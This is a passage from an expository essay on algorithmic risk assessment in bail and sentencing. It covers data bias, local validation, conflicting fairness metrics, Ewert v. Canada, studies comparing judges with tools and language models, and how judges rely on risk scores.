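These errors matter more because they don't affect everyone equally. Suppose 20 out of every 100 people released in each of two neighbourhoods commit a new crime. Police patrol the first neighbourhood heavily and arrest 10 of the 20 there, but only 5 of the 20 in the second. A tool trained on these arrests that uses the neighbourhood, or anything closely related to it, will rate people from the first as twice as risky. Testing the tool against arrest records would seem to confirm this, because the test data have the same flaw as the training data. Dyevre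 and Shahvaroughi therefore have more confidence in studies of missed court dates or breaches of parole conditions, because these outcomes depend less on how police use their resources.

Records can also miss new offences by people who move. Most of the American studies that Fazel and colleagues reviewed had access to only one state's databases, so a person who reoffended in another state would appear not to have reoffended. A judge should therefore read "a 33% risk of reoffending" as "33% of similar people had a new arrest on record here within the study period", and ask how long that period was.

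### Why a tool needs local validation

A tool that works well in one place may not work well in another. *Assessing the Dimensional Structure and Measurement Invariance of STABLE-2007 Scores*, a study of men on parole in California, explains that validity is a property of the scores in a particular sample, not of the instrument itself. A court might use the tool from the 1,000-defendant example in a county where only 10% of defendants reoffend. Even if it still flagged 60% of the people who reoffend and 30% of the rest, only 18% of those it labeled "high risk" would reoffend, compared with 33% of those given the same label before.

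Fazel and colleagues recommend that jurisdictions test a tool in independent studies when they introduce it. They cite guidelines that call for at least 100 people with the predicted outcome. If 20% of people reoffend, a study would need to follow at least 500 people, or thousands for a rare outcome such as violent crime. A small county may never have enough cases of its own. It could pool its records with similar counties, but a judge there should treat the tool's percentages as less precise than they look.

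### Two fairness tests that conflict

A tool can also work differently for different groups in the same court. Researchers measure this in several ways, and a tool that passes one test may have to fail another. Predictive parity requires that flagged people reoffend at the same rate in each group. Equalized odds requires that the tool correctly flag the same share of reoffenders in each group and wrongly flag the same share of non-reoffenders in each group.

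The 1,000 defendants fall into two groups of 500. In group A, 150 people will reoffend, and in group B, 50 will. The original tool flags 60% of the people who will reoffend and 30% of the rest in both groups, so it satisfies equalized odds. A redesigned tool still flags 60% of the people who will reoffend in each group, but it satisfies predictive parity instead of equalized odds.

| | Group A | Group B |
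|---|---|---|
| **Original tool** | | |
| Correctly flagged | 90 | 30 |
| Wrongly flagged | 105 | 135 |
| Share of flagged people who reoffend | 46% | 18% |
| Share of non-reoffenders wrongly flagged | 30% | 30% |
| **Redesigned tool** | | |
| Correctly flagged | 90 | 30 |
| Wrongly flagged | 135 | 45 |
| Share of flagged people who reoffend | 40% | 40% |
| Share of non-reoffenders wrongly flagged | 39% | 10% |

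With the original tool, a flagged person has a 46% risk in group A and an 18% risk in group B, so a judge who treats every flag the same way will be too harsh on group B. With the redesigned tool, a flag indicates the same risk in both groups, but among people who would never reoffend, those in group A are almost four times as likely to be flagged as those in group B.

No adjustment can fix both problems. The redesigned tool correctly flags three times as many people in group A, because three times as many people there reoffend. For a flag to indicate the same chance of reoffending in both groups, the tool must also wrongly flag three times as many people in group A. But only 350 people in group A will not reoffend, compared with 450 in group B, so a larger share of them must be wrongly flagged. Both problems can be fixed only if the groups reoffend at the same rate or the tool wrongly flags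 no one.

When a vendor says a tool is unbiased, a judge should ask by which measure. A review by Desmarais and colleagues found that bail tools generally performed comparably across racial and ethnic groups, although three studies reported lower validity for defendants of colour. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that this conclusion relied on predictive parity and that using equalized odds might have led to a different one. If police arrest members of one group more readily for the same conduct, the base rates may be distorted, and even a tool that satisfies predictive parity in the recorded data may overstate that group's risk.

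Leaving a characteristic out of a model does not necessarily make the model fairer. Women reoffend less often than men with similar records, so a model that ignores sex can overestimate women's risk.

### Whether group statistics apply to an individual

Even an accurate, calibrated and locally validated tool is open to the more basic objection that its scores describe groups, while the judge must decide about one person. The 33% figure, for example, describes 360 people. NACDL argues that risk tools cannot make individualised predictions. Jeffrey Ewert, a Canadian prisoner who challenged his own risk scores in court, uses the term "fallacy of division" in the title of his chapter, *Cookie-Cutter Corrections*, for the mistake of assuming that what is true of a whole is true of each part. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court required a warning that COMPAS scores rest on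 group data.

The objection is right that a 33% risk score cannot show whether a particular defendant will reoffend, but neither can any other method of prediction, because they all rely on evidence about other people. A judge who expects a man with two missed court dates to miss a third is relying on experience of other people who missed court. A psychologist who thinks that remorse is a good sign is relying on experience of other people who showed it. Even a prediction based on the man's own past assumes that people tend to go on behaving as they did before, and the evidence for that comes from other people. If group evidence were useless for predicting what individuals will do, judges could not make predictions about any defendant, and doctors could not tell patients the risks of an operation.

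A risk score may not apply to a particular defendant. Public Safety Canada's *What We Know and Don't Know About Risk Assessment with Offenders* states that applying group research to one person assumes that the person does not differ from the people in the research in ways relevant to risk. For example, a defendant who uses a wheelchair after an accident may have the same record as a healthy burglar but a very different chance of committing another burglary. When a lawyer says "my client is not a statistic", the judge can ask which fact sets the client apart and whether there is reason to think it changes the risk.

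The objection also has a moral version, which the reply does not address. A judge may accept 33% as the best available estimate and still think it wrong to imprison someone for longer because of what similar people did. This objection seems stronger at sentencing, where the court is supposed to punish the defendant for his own crime, than at a bail hearing, where the law requires a prediction.

### Ewert v. Canada

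In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), the Supreme Court of Canada considered the use of assessment tools on a prisoner who might not resemble the people in the research behind them. Ewert is Métis, one of Canada's Indigenous peoples, and was serving two life sentences for murder and attempted murder. The federal prison service had used psychological and statistical tools in decisions about his security level, his requests for escorted absences and whether to recommend parole. He challenged five of them, including Static-99 and a checklist for psychopathy. Their developers had built and tested them mainly on non-Indigenous people, and he argued that nobody had shown they worked for Indigenous people.

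The case is hard because nobody had shown that the tools failed, either. Ewert's expert, the psychologist Stephen Hart, testified that the tools were more likely than not to work somewhat differently for Indigenous people, but he could not say whether the bias might be small enough to tolerate or profound. The Federal Court of Appeal had ruled against Ewert because he had not proved that the tools produced, or were likely to produce, false results.

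The Supreme Court decided, by seven votes to two, that he did not have to. A statute required the prison service to take "all reasonable steps" to ensure that its information about prisoners was as accurate as possible. The service had known of the concerns since 2000 and could have researched the tools, but had not. The majority held that this inaction broke the law. To keep using the tools, the service would at least have to study whether they worked differently for Indigenous prisoners. The two dissenting judges read the statute as requiring the service to keep accurate records, including records of test scores, but not to check whether the tests were valid.

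The majority placed the burden on the agency, which seems right for opaque tools generally. A prisoner cannot get thousands of other prisoners' records or run a validation study, while the agency that uses the tool can. The majority also noted that an inaccurate tool may underestimate risk, so testing protects the public as well as prisoners.

But Ewert lost his constitutional claims, partly because uncertainty about a tool's accuracy did not prove that using it was arbitrary. The court's declaration also left every past decision about him in place, so he would have to challenge each one separately.

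Later research supports the court's decision not to assume the answer. Public Safety Canada's *Evaluation of Risk Assessment Tools for Indigenous Individuals* compared Indigenous and White men convicted of sexual crimes. Static-99R, the revised Static-99, had an AUC of 0.66 for Indigenous men and 0.72 for White men, and its predicted reoffending rates matched the actual rates for the Indigenous group. A related tool, Static-2002R, had an AUC of only 0.61 for Indigenous men and overestimated their risk, though this result came from just 101 Indigenous men. Lee, Hanson and Blais, who conducted the evaluation, disclose that Hanson co-authored both tools. *Predictive accuracy of Static-99R across different racial/ethnic groups* (Ahmed, Lee and Helmus, 2023) combined the available studies and was more cautious. It found that Static-99R predicted reoffending by Indigenous men, but significantly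 less accurately than for others, and that two studies of its calibration disagreed.

Across a wider range of tools, *Risk assessment and recidivism among Indigenous and non-Indigenous persons* (2025) found similar predictive validity overall for the two populations in 45 studies, with some evidence that the family of tools that includes the LSI-R predicts less accurately for Indigenous people. An average like this can hide large differences between tools. *Too risky to use, or too risky not to?* (2024) reviewed 91 studies of 22 tools. Two of the five tools Ewert had challenged, the psychopathy checklist and the Violence Risk Scale for sexual offenders, were among the best for both accuracy and consistency across groups. The two with the weakest predictive validity were the Static Factors Assessment and the Dynamic Factors Identification and Analysis–Revised, neither of which Ewert had challenged.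 According to the Correctional Service of Canada's *Criminal Risk Index Validation for Indigenous and Non-Indigenous Men* (2023), these two are the core components of the assessment every federal prisoner receives on arrival.

Before this research existed, a judge reviewing a decision like those about Ewert would have had no good option, because nobody had checked the score's percentages for Indigenous people or the impression of the prisoner that the judge would otherwise have to rely on. The trial judge in Ewert's case found that the scores should not be relied upon "in and of themselves", which is a reasonable middle course. An untested score may rank people better than chance, so it can prompt a closer look at the file. But without calibration for the relevant group, the judge does not know which side of any detention threshold the prisoner is on.

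## Whether the tool or the judge predicts better

Even a validated and calibrated tool can be useless to a judge who predicts better without it. If the tool ranks seven out of ten pairs of defendants correctly and the judge would rank eight correctly, following the tool makes decisions worse. A tool is worth following only where it adds to what the judge already knows, so a validated tool must still be compared with judges.

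### Shared facts, private facts and noise

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi sort the influences on a prediction into three kinds. Shared facts (X) are in the records, such as age and past convictions, so both the tool and the judge can use them. Private facts (U) are relevant to the risk, but only the judge sees them. Noise (ε) is anything that sways the judge without helping to predict what the defendant will do, such as tiredness or the defendant's manner. In symbols:

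tool's prediction = f(X)

judge's prediction = g(X, U, ε)

Here f and g are how the tool and the judge, respectively, combine their information. The judge's main advantage is U, while the tool's advantages are that it has no ε and weighs the shared facts the same way every time.

In the robbery case, the defendant's age and his missed court date are shared facts. His drug treatment programme is a private fact if people who complete such programmes offend less. His sullen expression at the hearing is probably noise. It is hard for the judge to separate private facts from noise because they appear together and can feel equally informative.

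Judges may also use less of their information than they think. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 1975 study of judges who said they weighed many factors when setting bail but seemed to rely almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. In a later experiment, a rule with only two factors best fit the decisions of about three-quarters of the participants.

### Two obstacles to a fair comparison

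Researchers cannot simply count how often the judge and the tool were right, because nobody sees what detained defendants would have done if released. Nor can researchers safely assume that detained defendants would have behaved like released ones with the same record. Suppose a judge sees two men with identical records and detains the one who threatened a witness in the corridor. The released man's good behaviour is weak evidence of how the other would have behaved. The assumption ignores facts that the judge knows but the record omits, and those facts are what might make the judge better than the tool.

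Judges' decisions are also hard to compare with a tool's predictions because judges have aims besides prediction. A judge who releases a high-risk mother of three may have estimated her risk correctly and decided that jail would do more harm, so her release shouldn't be counted as a bad prediction. The problem is worse at sentencing, where judges also consider punishment, deterrence and remorse.

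Laboratory experiments avoid both obstacles by asking volunteers to predict reoffending in past cases with known outcomes. The volunteers sometimes do as well as the algorithm, but they usually work from a short list of relevant facts, without the distractions of a courtroom. In one well-known experiment, they also learned after each guess whether they had been right, which is feedback that judges don't get.

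A better method relies on some judges being stricter than others. Suppose a lenient judge and a strict judge are each randomly assigned 100 defendants. The lenient judge releases 90, of whom 18 miss court. The strict judge releases 80, of whom 15 miss court. Since the two groups are alike, the strict judge's ten extra detentions prevented about three missed hearings. Researchers can then use the tool to pick the ten riskiest of the lenient judge's 90 released defendants and count how many missed court. If six did, the strict judge could have prevented twice as many missed hearings with the same number of detentions. Researchers don't have to guess how these ten defendants would have behaved if released, because the lenient judge released them all.

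### Bail judges in New York

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) applied this method to records of 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. Which judge heard a case depended largely on who was working that day. State law also required bail judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would miss court, which reduces the problem of judges having other aims. The researchers trained a black-box model made of decision trees built in sequence, each correcting errors made by the earlier ones. Its inputs were the defendant's current charge, criminal record and age.

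Judges released 48.5% of the riskiest 1% of defendants, and 56.3% of those released missed court. Leniency alone does not explain this, because the additional people whom stricter judges detained were not the riskiest of those whom lenient judges release. Compared with the most lenient fifth of judges, the others detained an extra 13 percentage points of defendants and reduced missed court dates by 18.7%. Detaining people in order of predicted risk would have achieved the same reduction with only an extra 6.3 points.

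The study's best-known figures come from a simulation in which the algorithm makes every decision. *Machine learning in bail decisions and judges’ trustworthiness* (Morin-Martel, 2023) quotes the ranges from the published version. The algorithm could cut "crime", which here mainly means missed court dates, by 14.4% to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by 18.5% to 41.9% without more crime. These figures are less certain than the finding about strict judges, because the simulation releases some people whom judges had detained, and the researchers had to estimate what those people would have done. No court has tried letting the algorithm decide every case, and real judges would not follow every recommendation.

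Kleinberg and colleagues also tested whether the judges' private facts helped. They trained a second model to predict the judges' own decisions from the shared facts, then released defendants in the order in which this "predicted judge" would have released them. The predicted judge had less information than the real judges but did better. So whatever led the real judges to depart from their usual pattern seems to have been mostly noise. Morin-Martel attributes this to people giving too much weight to striking details and too little to statistics.

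A plain logistic regression also beat the judges, with about four-fifths of the black box's gain, so the result is not an argument for black boxes in particular. The judges also had some help, since they already received a recommendation from a six-item checklist.

Rambachan and Ludwig (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, applied a stricter test to the same records. They asked whether a judge's decisions could be justified by any facts known only to the judge, combined with any reasonable view of how bad each kind of error is. Suppose a judge releases some defendants from a high-risk group, and 50% of them miss court. The same judge detains others from a low-risk group, of whom at most 30% would have missed court, judging by what happened when lenient judges released similar people. No single risk threshold for detention fits both decisions.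 Facts known only to the judge can't justify them either, because a judge who used such facts well would have released the safer people and detained the riskier ones.

At least 20% of the 25 judges with the most cases failed this test, which is only five people. The figure is a minimum because a judge can pass and still make mistakes that don't show up in the data. The share rose to 32% when the researchers allowed judges' preferences to depend on race and on whether the charge was a felony, instead of on race and age. But the test assumes that preferences depend only on a few recorded characteristics. If a judge is reluctant to jail parents, and parents miss court more often, the judge could fail without mispredicting anything.

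The largest mistakes all concerned defendants in the lowest or highest fifth of predicted risk. The judges treated these two groups too much alike, while their decisions about people in the middle passed the test. Replacing only the mistaken judges with a statistical rule improved results under most assumptions about how harmful unnecessary detention is. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the results of replacing every judge were less clear and depended on how one weighed the two kinds of error.

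### The PSA against judges in Wisconsin

The PSA did worse in a similar comparison. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed interim data from a randomised trial of 1,891 cases in Dane County, Wisconsin. The judge chose between cash bail and release on a promise to return, and saw the PSA in a random half of the cases. In the other half, the researchers could compare the judge's unaided decisions with what the PSA would have recommended.

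The PSA was harsher than the judge. In 943 cases decided without it, the judge imposed cash bail 238 times, while the PSA would have recommended it 344 times. The researchers could not see how people given cash bail would have behaved if released on a simple promise, so they calculated a range of possible results. Across the whole sample, following the PSA would have led to more unnecessary cash bail than the judge imposed, even at the end of the range most favourable to the PSA. The PSA was not clearly better at identifying people who would go on to offend or miss court.

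The judge may have benefited from information that the PSA does not use. A presentation of the trial by Imai, Ben-Michael and colleagues (2024) mentions two examples, the police officer's affidavit about the arrest and what the defence lawyer says about the defendant's family and job.

Whether the judge or the tool is preferable depends partly on how bad each kind of error is. Ben-Michael and colleagues weighted each error from 1 to 100 times as heavily as the other, and the PSA was not clearly better at any weighting. For new violent crime, the judge was clearly better as long as a missed violent crime counted as no more than about three times as bad as an unnecessary cash bail. Many people would put that ratio much higher, and at higher ratios the data do not show clearly which is better.

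### How all of these results can be true

The studies tested different tools. The New York algorithm could combine the details of a criminal record in complicated ways, whereas the PSA is a short points table. The PSA's recommendations also depend on local policy, so a good score can still lead to a bad recommendation. In an invented example to illustrate this, 20 of 100 defendants would miss court.

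| | Detained | Correctly | Wrongly | Missed | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 25 | 8 | 17 | 12 | 29 |
| Tool with its own threshold | 37 | 12 | 25 | 8 | 33 |
| Tool at the judge's detention rate | 25 | 10 | 15 | 10 | 25 |

The tool ranks people better than the judge does, but it makes more errors when it uses its own threshold. Kleinberg and colleagues made a comparison like the one between the first and last rows, while Ben-Michael and colleagues compared the first two. A harsh policy probably doesn't fully explain the Wisconsin result, though, because if it did, the extra cash bail should have caught noticeably more people who went on to offend.

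Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2022) found that when bail judges overrode an algorithm's recommendations, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a later version of this work, which found that the weaker judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, although this predicted little. The stronger judges paid more attention to aggravating circumstances. An average over many judges therefore hides the fact that some can learn useful things in the courtroom that the algorithm lacks, while others are misled by irrelevant details.

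The results from New York and Wisconsin also overlap somewhat on where a tool helps. Rambachan and Ludwig found the worst mistakes at the extremes of risk. Ben-Michael and colleagues calculated that a judge should follow the PSA only when the scores for missing court and new crime are relatively high and the violence flag is present. But the benefit was tiny, so a judge in Dane County would lose little by ignoring the PSA altogether.

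### Whether judges already behave like algorithms

A tool cannot be criticised merely for being mechanical if the judge already follows a simple rule. In *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for such rules in 22,361 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas. The team included Garrett and Rudin, the advocates of glass-box AI. They searched for small decision trees that reproduced each magistrate's decisions from facts such as age, pending cases and past revocations of bail.

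Depending on the magistrate, between 2% and 33% of decisions fitted none of the good trees. A small tree reproduced 75% to 100% of the rest. But magistrates refused release on a personal bond in 82.5% of all cases, so a rule that always predicted refusal would also be right most of the time.

The differences between magistrates are more troubling. In similar cases, a magistrate repeated their own decision 76% of the time, but two magistrates agreed only about 55% of the time. One pair disagreed in 94% of cases involving people aged 24 or younger. The two cannot both have been right about these young defendants unless they had different aims. The study did not measure who later offended, so it cannot show which magistrate predicted better.

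The researchers also read the files of a sample of decisions that no tree could explain. Every one involved an error in the data, a charge from outside the county or a detail that the magistrate had mentioned but the database lacked. A judge can have a reason for departing from their usual pattern even if that reason is not a good predictor, so these cases don't necessarily contradict the New York finding that such departures were mostly noise. Some of the missing information, such as a pending charge in another county, was very likely relevant, and a tool without it would have been wrong about those defendants.

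### Language models and the average judge

Researchers can check a bail tool's predictions against later events. When they test language models on sentencing or appeals, they have no later outcome to check against, so they must choose another standard.

*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compared versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude with 123 retired judges by having them all propose sentences in two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence. The models' sentences varied less than the judges' and were closer to the judges' average than the judges typically were. The study argues that models that beat the judges on this measure are also closer to any plausible correct sentence, and so can be more accurate, even though nobody knows what the correct sentence is.

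Agreement with the judges' average sentence is good evidence of a model's accuracy only if that average is about right, and judges who share a bias will have a biased average. Suppose five judges propose 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12 years, and a model always proposes 9. The model is 1 year from the judges' average of 8, while the judges are 2.4 years from it on average. But if the right sentence is 4 years, the model is off by 5 years and the judges by only 4 on average. The models' consistency still has some value, since an offender's sentence should not depend on which judge is available. A court could also get much of that benefit by showing judges the range of sentences their colleagues impose.

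### Language models and the letter of the law

Another possible standard is whether the decision follows the law. Posner and Saran (2026), in *Judge AI*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o an appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The question was whether to uphold the conviction of a defendant who had supported an army that committed war crimes. In different versions of the case, the precedent, an earlier ruling on the same legal point, favoured either upholding or reversing the conviction. The defendant also varied: he was either remorseful and later worked for reconciliation, or unrepentant and mocked the court. His character had no obvious bearing on the legal question.

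In Posner and Saran's experiment, GPT-4o followed the precedent and ignored the defendant's character, while the judges tended to do the opposite. When the precedent favoured conviction and the defendant was sympathetic, the model upheld the conviction in all 25 runs, but only about 40% of the judges did. None of the judges mentioned sympathy in their written reasons. When Posner and Saran told the model that sympathy influences real judges and should influence it too, it typically acknowledged the defendant's good works but dismissed them.

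Posner and Saran reran the experiment on newer models, including Gemini 3 Pro. Most also followed precedent, though a few showed some sympathy. These models could read the full documents, whereas GPT-4o had worked partly from summaries. The human sample was small, and participants had an hour for each decision. The precedent was persuasive rather than binding, so a judge could lawfully depart from it.

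It is unclear whether the model or the judges did better. Posner and Saran infer that the model was probably worse, because law students in an earlier experiment had also followed precedent, and students are not better judges than professionals. This inference seems weak, since experience can make someone a better judge overall and still leave them more easily swayed by a likeable defendant. They argue more convincingly that rules are incomplete, and that a judge who can depart from them may prevent a result that almost everyone would consider unjust.

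The right standard depends on the decision. When a judge is deciding whether a man is legally guilty, it is hard to defend convicting him more readily because he is unpleasant, so the model's strictness seems to be an advantage. At sentencing, remorse may properly count, and a model that gave it no weight would leave out part of the judge's task. Following the rules is also a poor test of a bail decision when the rule itself requires the judge to make a prediction.

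### What the studies leave open about newer AI

Most of the risk tools in this research are much simpler than current AI, and the language models are mostly old. Ben-Michael and colleagues also tested Llama 3, an open model from 2024, and found that following its recommendations would have led to more unnecessary cash bail than the judge's decisions did. But they gave it only the PSA's inputs for each defendant, without the affidavit or anything the defence lawyer said.

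A current model could read both, along with a transcript of the hearing, and would then have some of the facts that only the judge has now. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that language models could in theory use documents such as clinical reports, but that this would raise new questions about whether the measurements are valid. The model would also pick up some of the noise. If an officer's report calls the defendant "hostile", the word may reflect the officer's mood as much as the defendant's risk.

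Therefore, neither the PSA's failure in Dane County nor the New York algorithm's success shows how a newer system would perform. A court could find out by running the new system on the same cases as its judges, recording its recommendations without showing them to anyone, and comparing them with the judges' decisions at the same detention rate.

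## Reliance and deference

A tool that predicts better than a judge will improve decisions only if the judge follows it in the right cases. Many lawyers fear that judges will trust such tools too much, while the tools' promoters worry that judges will ignore them. Studies of American judges who receive risk scores have mostly found that the scores have modest effects and that judges often override them. In Spain, however, police officers almost always accept the risk scores they receive in cases where a woman's life may be in danger.

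### Agreement, reliance and automation bias

Suppose the judge in the robbery case reads a PSA report that recommends detention, and then detains the defendant. The judge may have intended to detain him anyway because he shot someone. In that case the judge agrees with the tool but does not rely on it, because reliance means letting the output change or settle the decision. If the judge was inclined to release him but decided to detain him because of the score, the judge did rely on the tool, perhaps sensibly.

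Deference goes further than reliance, because a judge who defers adopts the tool's output in place of their own assessment of the case, for instance by detaining everyone the tool recommends detaining. A judge may deliberately choose to do this after seeing good evidence that the tool predicts better. Automation bias is a failure of attention in which people tend to follow automated advice without looking for or heeding contrary information. Suppose a defendant's score is too high because a database wrongly lists an old charge as pending, and the court file shows that the charge was dismissed last year. A judge who follows the score without opening the file has probably fallen into automation bias.

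Appropriate reliance means following the tool when it is right and departing from it when it is wrong. No judge can do this perfectly, because nobody knows at the hearing which recommendations are right. The term therefore describes a judge's record over many cases, and one bad result does not show that the judge was wrong to follow the tool.

### Why the rate of following does not measure quality

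Suppose a tool gives the right answer in 65 of 100 yes-or-no cases, and a judge follows it in 70 of them. Let *a* be the number of correct recommendations the judge follows. The judge then follows 70 − *a* wrong ones and rejects the other *a* − 35 wrong ones. In a yes-or-no case, rejecting a wrong answer gives the right one, so

right decisions = *a* + (*a* − 35) = 2*a* − 35

The tool gives 65 right answers and 35 wrong ones, so between 35 and 65 of the 70 answers that the judge follows are right. The judge may therefore be right in as few as 35 cases, if the 30 rejected answers were all right, or as many as 95, if they were all wrong.

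| | Follows correct advice | Follows wrong advice | Rejects correct advice | Rejects wrong advice | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible judge | 65 | 5 | 0 | 30 | 95 |
| Judge who equals the tool | 50 | 20 | 15 | 15 | 65 |
| Worst possible judge | 35 | 35 | 30 | 0 | 35 |

All three judges override the tool 30 times. The middle row shows that overrides improve on the tool only if more than half of them are right. A judge who picked the 30 cases at random would be right in about 56 of the 100, fewer than by always following the tool. A judge with no special insight into a case is therefore more likely to make an error by overriding a tool that is usually right.

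### What the Dane County judge did with the PSA

The rate at which judges follow a tool also includes cases where they would have made the same decision without it. The randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, shows how common this can be. According to counts presented by Ben-Michael and colleagues, the judge's decision matched the PSA's recommendation in 69.9% of the 943 cases where the judge did not see it, and in 75.5% of the 948 cases where the judge did. Most of the agreement in the second group would therefore have happened anyway. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that judges followed the PSA 70% of the time when they had it, but in the trial's counts this is the rate of agreement when they did not.

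The recommendation had some influence in both directions. When the PSA recommended cash bail, the judge imposed it in 43% of cases without seeing the recommendation and in 52% after seeing it. When the PSA recommended release on a promise to return, the judge agreed in 85% of cases without seeing the recommendation and in 89% after seeing it. The overall share of defendants given cash bail stayed at about a quarter.

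These changes did not detectably improve the decisions. Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant difference in the judge's errors with and without the PSA, whether they counted missed court dates, new crimes or new violent crimes. The decisions that moved towards the PSA may have been wrong about as often as right. A further analysis found that the judge did not necessarily override the PSA correctly either. The results are interim and come from one county, so they are weak evidence about other tools or judges.

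### How a trial can change the judge's reliance

The trial's design may have affected how much the judge relied on the PSA. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, point out that a single judge decided all the cases and saw the score only in the even-numbered ones. A judge who wants to decide every case the same way may find it simplest to ignore a score that is missing from half of them.

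In their model, *J* is the probability that the judge gives way when the tool disagrees. It depends on *s*, the share of earlier cases in which the judge saw the score:

*J* = *b* + *a* × *s*

Here *b* is the judge's initial tendency to defer to the tool, and *a* is how much exposure to the score adds to it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that *b* is 10%, *a* is 40%, and always following the tool would raise the detention rate by 20 percentage points. A judge who sees the score in half the cases defers 30% of the time, so the score raises detention by 6 points in those cases. A judge who sees it in every case defers 50% of the time, so it raises detention by 10 points. A trial that shows one judge the score in every other case would therefore measure a 6-point effect, even though the effect would be 10 points if the court used the score in every case. Giving the score to one judge in all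 cases and to a similar judge in none would measure the larger effect.

Exposure can also reduce reliance. A judge may stop responding to "high risk" flags after seeing more than the court can act on, or may lose trust in the tool after learning of its mistakes. The Dane County researchers tested whether one case influenced the next and found no sign that it did, but Raji and Liu argue that this test could detect only effects of the order of cases, not of the overall share of cases with a score. Raji and Liu tested their models only in simulations, so how judges really respond remains an open question. In one simulation using the Dane County data, the estimated effect of the PSA on decisions about non-white women changed by up to a factor of ten depending on how often the simulated judges saw it.

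### Sentencing in Virginia

Evidence from Virginia covers far more judges. According to *Judging Risk*, Virginia was the first state to build risk assessment into its sentencing guidelines so that low-risk drug and property offenders could receive alternative sentences. Since 2002, worksheets across the state have recommended an alternative to jail or prison for people convicted of drug, larceny or fraud offences who score below a cut-off.

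In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) compared people whose risk scores were just below the cut-off with people whose scores were just above it. The two groups were nearly alike, except that the tool recommended alternatives to jail or prison only for those below the cut-off, so a difference in their sentences shows the recommendation's influence. Those just below were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Even so, judges gave alternatives to fewer than half of the people for whom the tool recommended them.

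The tool shifted punishment from people with low scores to people with high scores but did not reduce the overall incarceration rate for these offences. Stevenson and Doleac also found no robust evidence that it reduced reoffending. Its influence seemed to decline over the years, which they took as a sign that judges did not find it useful.

Age explains part of this. Young people reoffend more often, so the tool gives them high scores, but judges traditionally treat youth as a reason for leniency. Had judges fully complied with the tool, the chance of incarceration for young defendants would have risen by 15 percentage points relative to older ones, but it rose by only 4. In the published version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) suggest that judges departed from the tool because they had aims besides preventing new crimes, so these overrides were not necessarily mistakes. Reoffending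 rates alone therefore cannot show whether a judge relied appropriately on a risk score at sentencing.

Sentences for sexual offences in Virginia became shorter on average after the state introduced a separate tool for them, even though a high score raises the upper limit of the recommended sentence and a low score changes nothing. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score may protect a judge from political blame if the person reoffends. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, offers a similar explanation for a result from bail hearings. Recommendations of leniency made lenient decisions 30% to 40% more common in borderline cases, perhaps because they reduced the consequences of mistakes for the judge. A judge who relies on a recommendation for protection from blame would have the same reason to rely on an inaccurate tool.

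Yi-Jen Ho, a management scholar at Tulane University, reached the more favourable conclusion that following the AI tool's recommendations reduces both incarceration and reoffending, based on over 50,000 Virginia convictions. According to Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders*, the recommendations increased the likelihood of avoiding incarceration by 16% for drug crimes, 11% for fraud and 6% for larceny. When the tool recommended an alternative to incarceration and the judge agreed, about 14% of people reoffended, compared with almost 26% when the judge chose incarceration instead.

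The comparison of reoffending rates does not establish this. Judges chose whom to jail, and they may have picked people with warning signs that the score missed. Those people would have reoffended more often whatever their sentence, in which case the overrides might have been well chosen. Stevenson and Doleac tested whether jail itself made people more likely to reoffend. Among people near the cut-off, they found that incarceration reduced reoffending for up to seven years after sentencing.

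Ho's finding about race is a better reason for concern. Judges rejected recommendations of leniency more often for Black defendants than for similar white defendants, whose jail terms were about a month shorter. Stevenson and Doleac found no statewide increase in racial disparities, but found one in the courts that responded most to the tool. Even if a tool scored everyone fairly, judges could treat people unequally by choosing when to follow it.

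### Which judges' overrides helped

Judges who override a tool at the same rate can get very different results. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied 37,855 bail cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. The judges rejected 12% of the algorithm's recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain. The recommendations still influenced them, since release rates fell by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where the recommendation changed from release to detention.

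As in the New York study, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. Overrides added an average of 2.4 percentage points to the share of released defendants who missed court or were arrested again. Nearly 70% of judges chose their overrides no better than chance, while the best 10% outperformed the algorithm.

The stronger and weaker judges overrode the algorithm at similar rates and for defendants with similar records. They differed in how they used facts that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the stronger judges reported giving more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, and the weaker judges to demographic factors such as race. The stronger judges were also more likely to order treatment or counselling instead of money bail.

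Weaker judges reacted more to events unrelated to the defendant. If they had recently heard the case of someone else arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, they detained more low-risk people. A graph in *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), a National Bureau of Economic Research summary, shows that their release rate fell by up to about 12 percentage points.

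A judge cannot easily tell whether they are among those who beat the algorithm. The judges who beat it had similar politics and years of experience to those who did not, but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. The researchers could estimate how many judges beat the algorithm, but their data were too imprecise to identify each one reliably. The judges in the study usually decided from a written report before the hearing. Judges who listen to the lawyers first may have more useful information for an override, or more distractions.

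### Experiments with lay people

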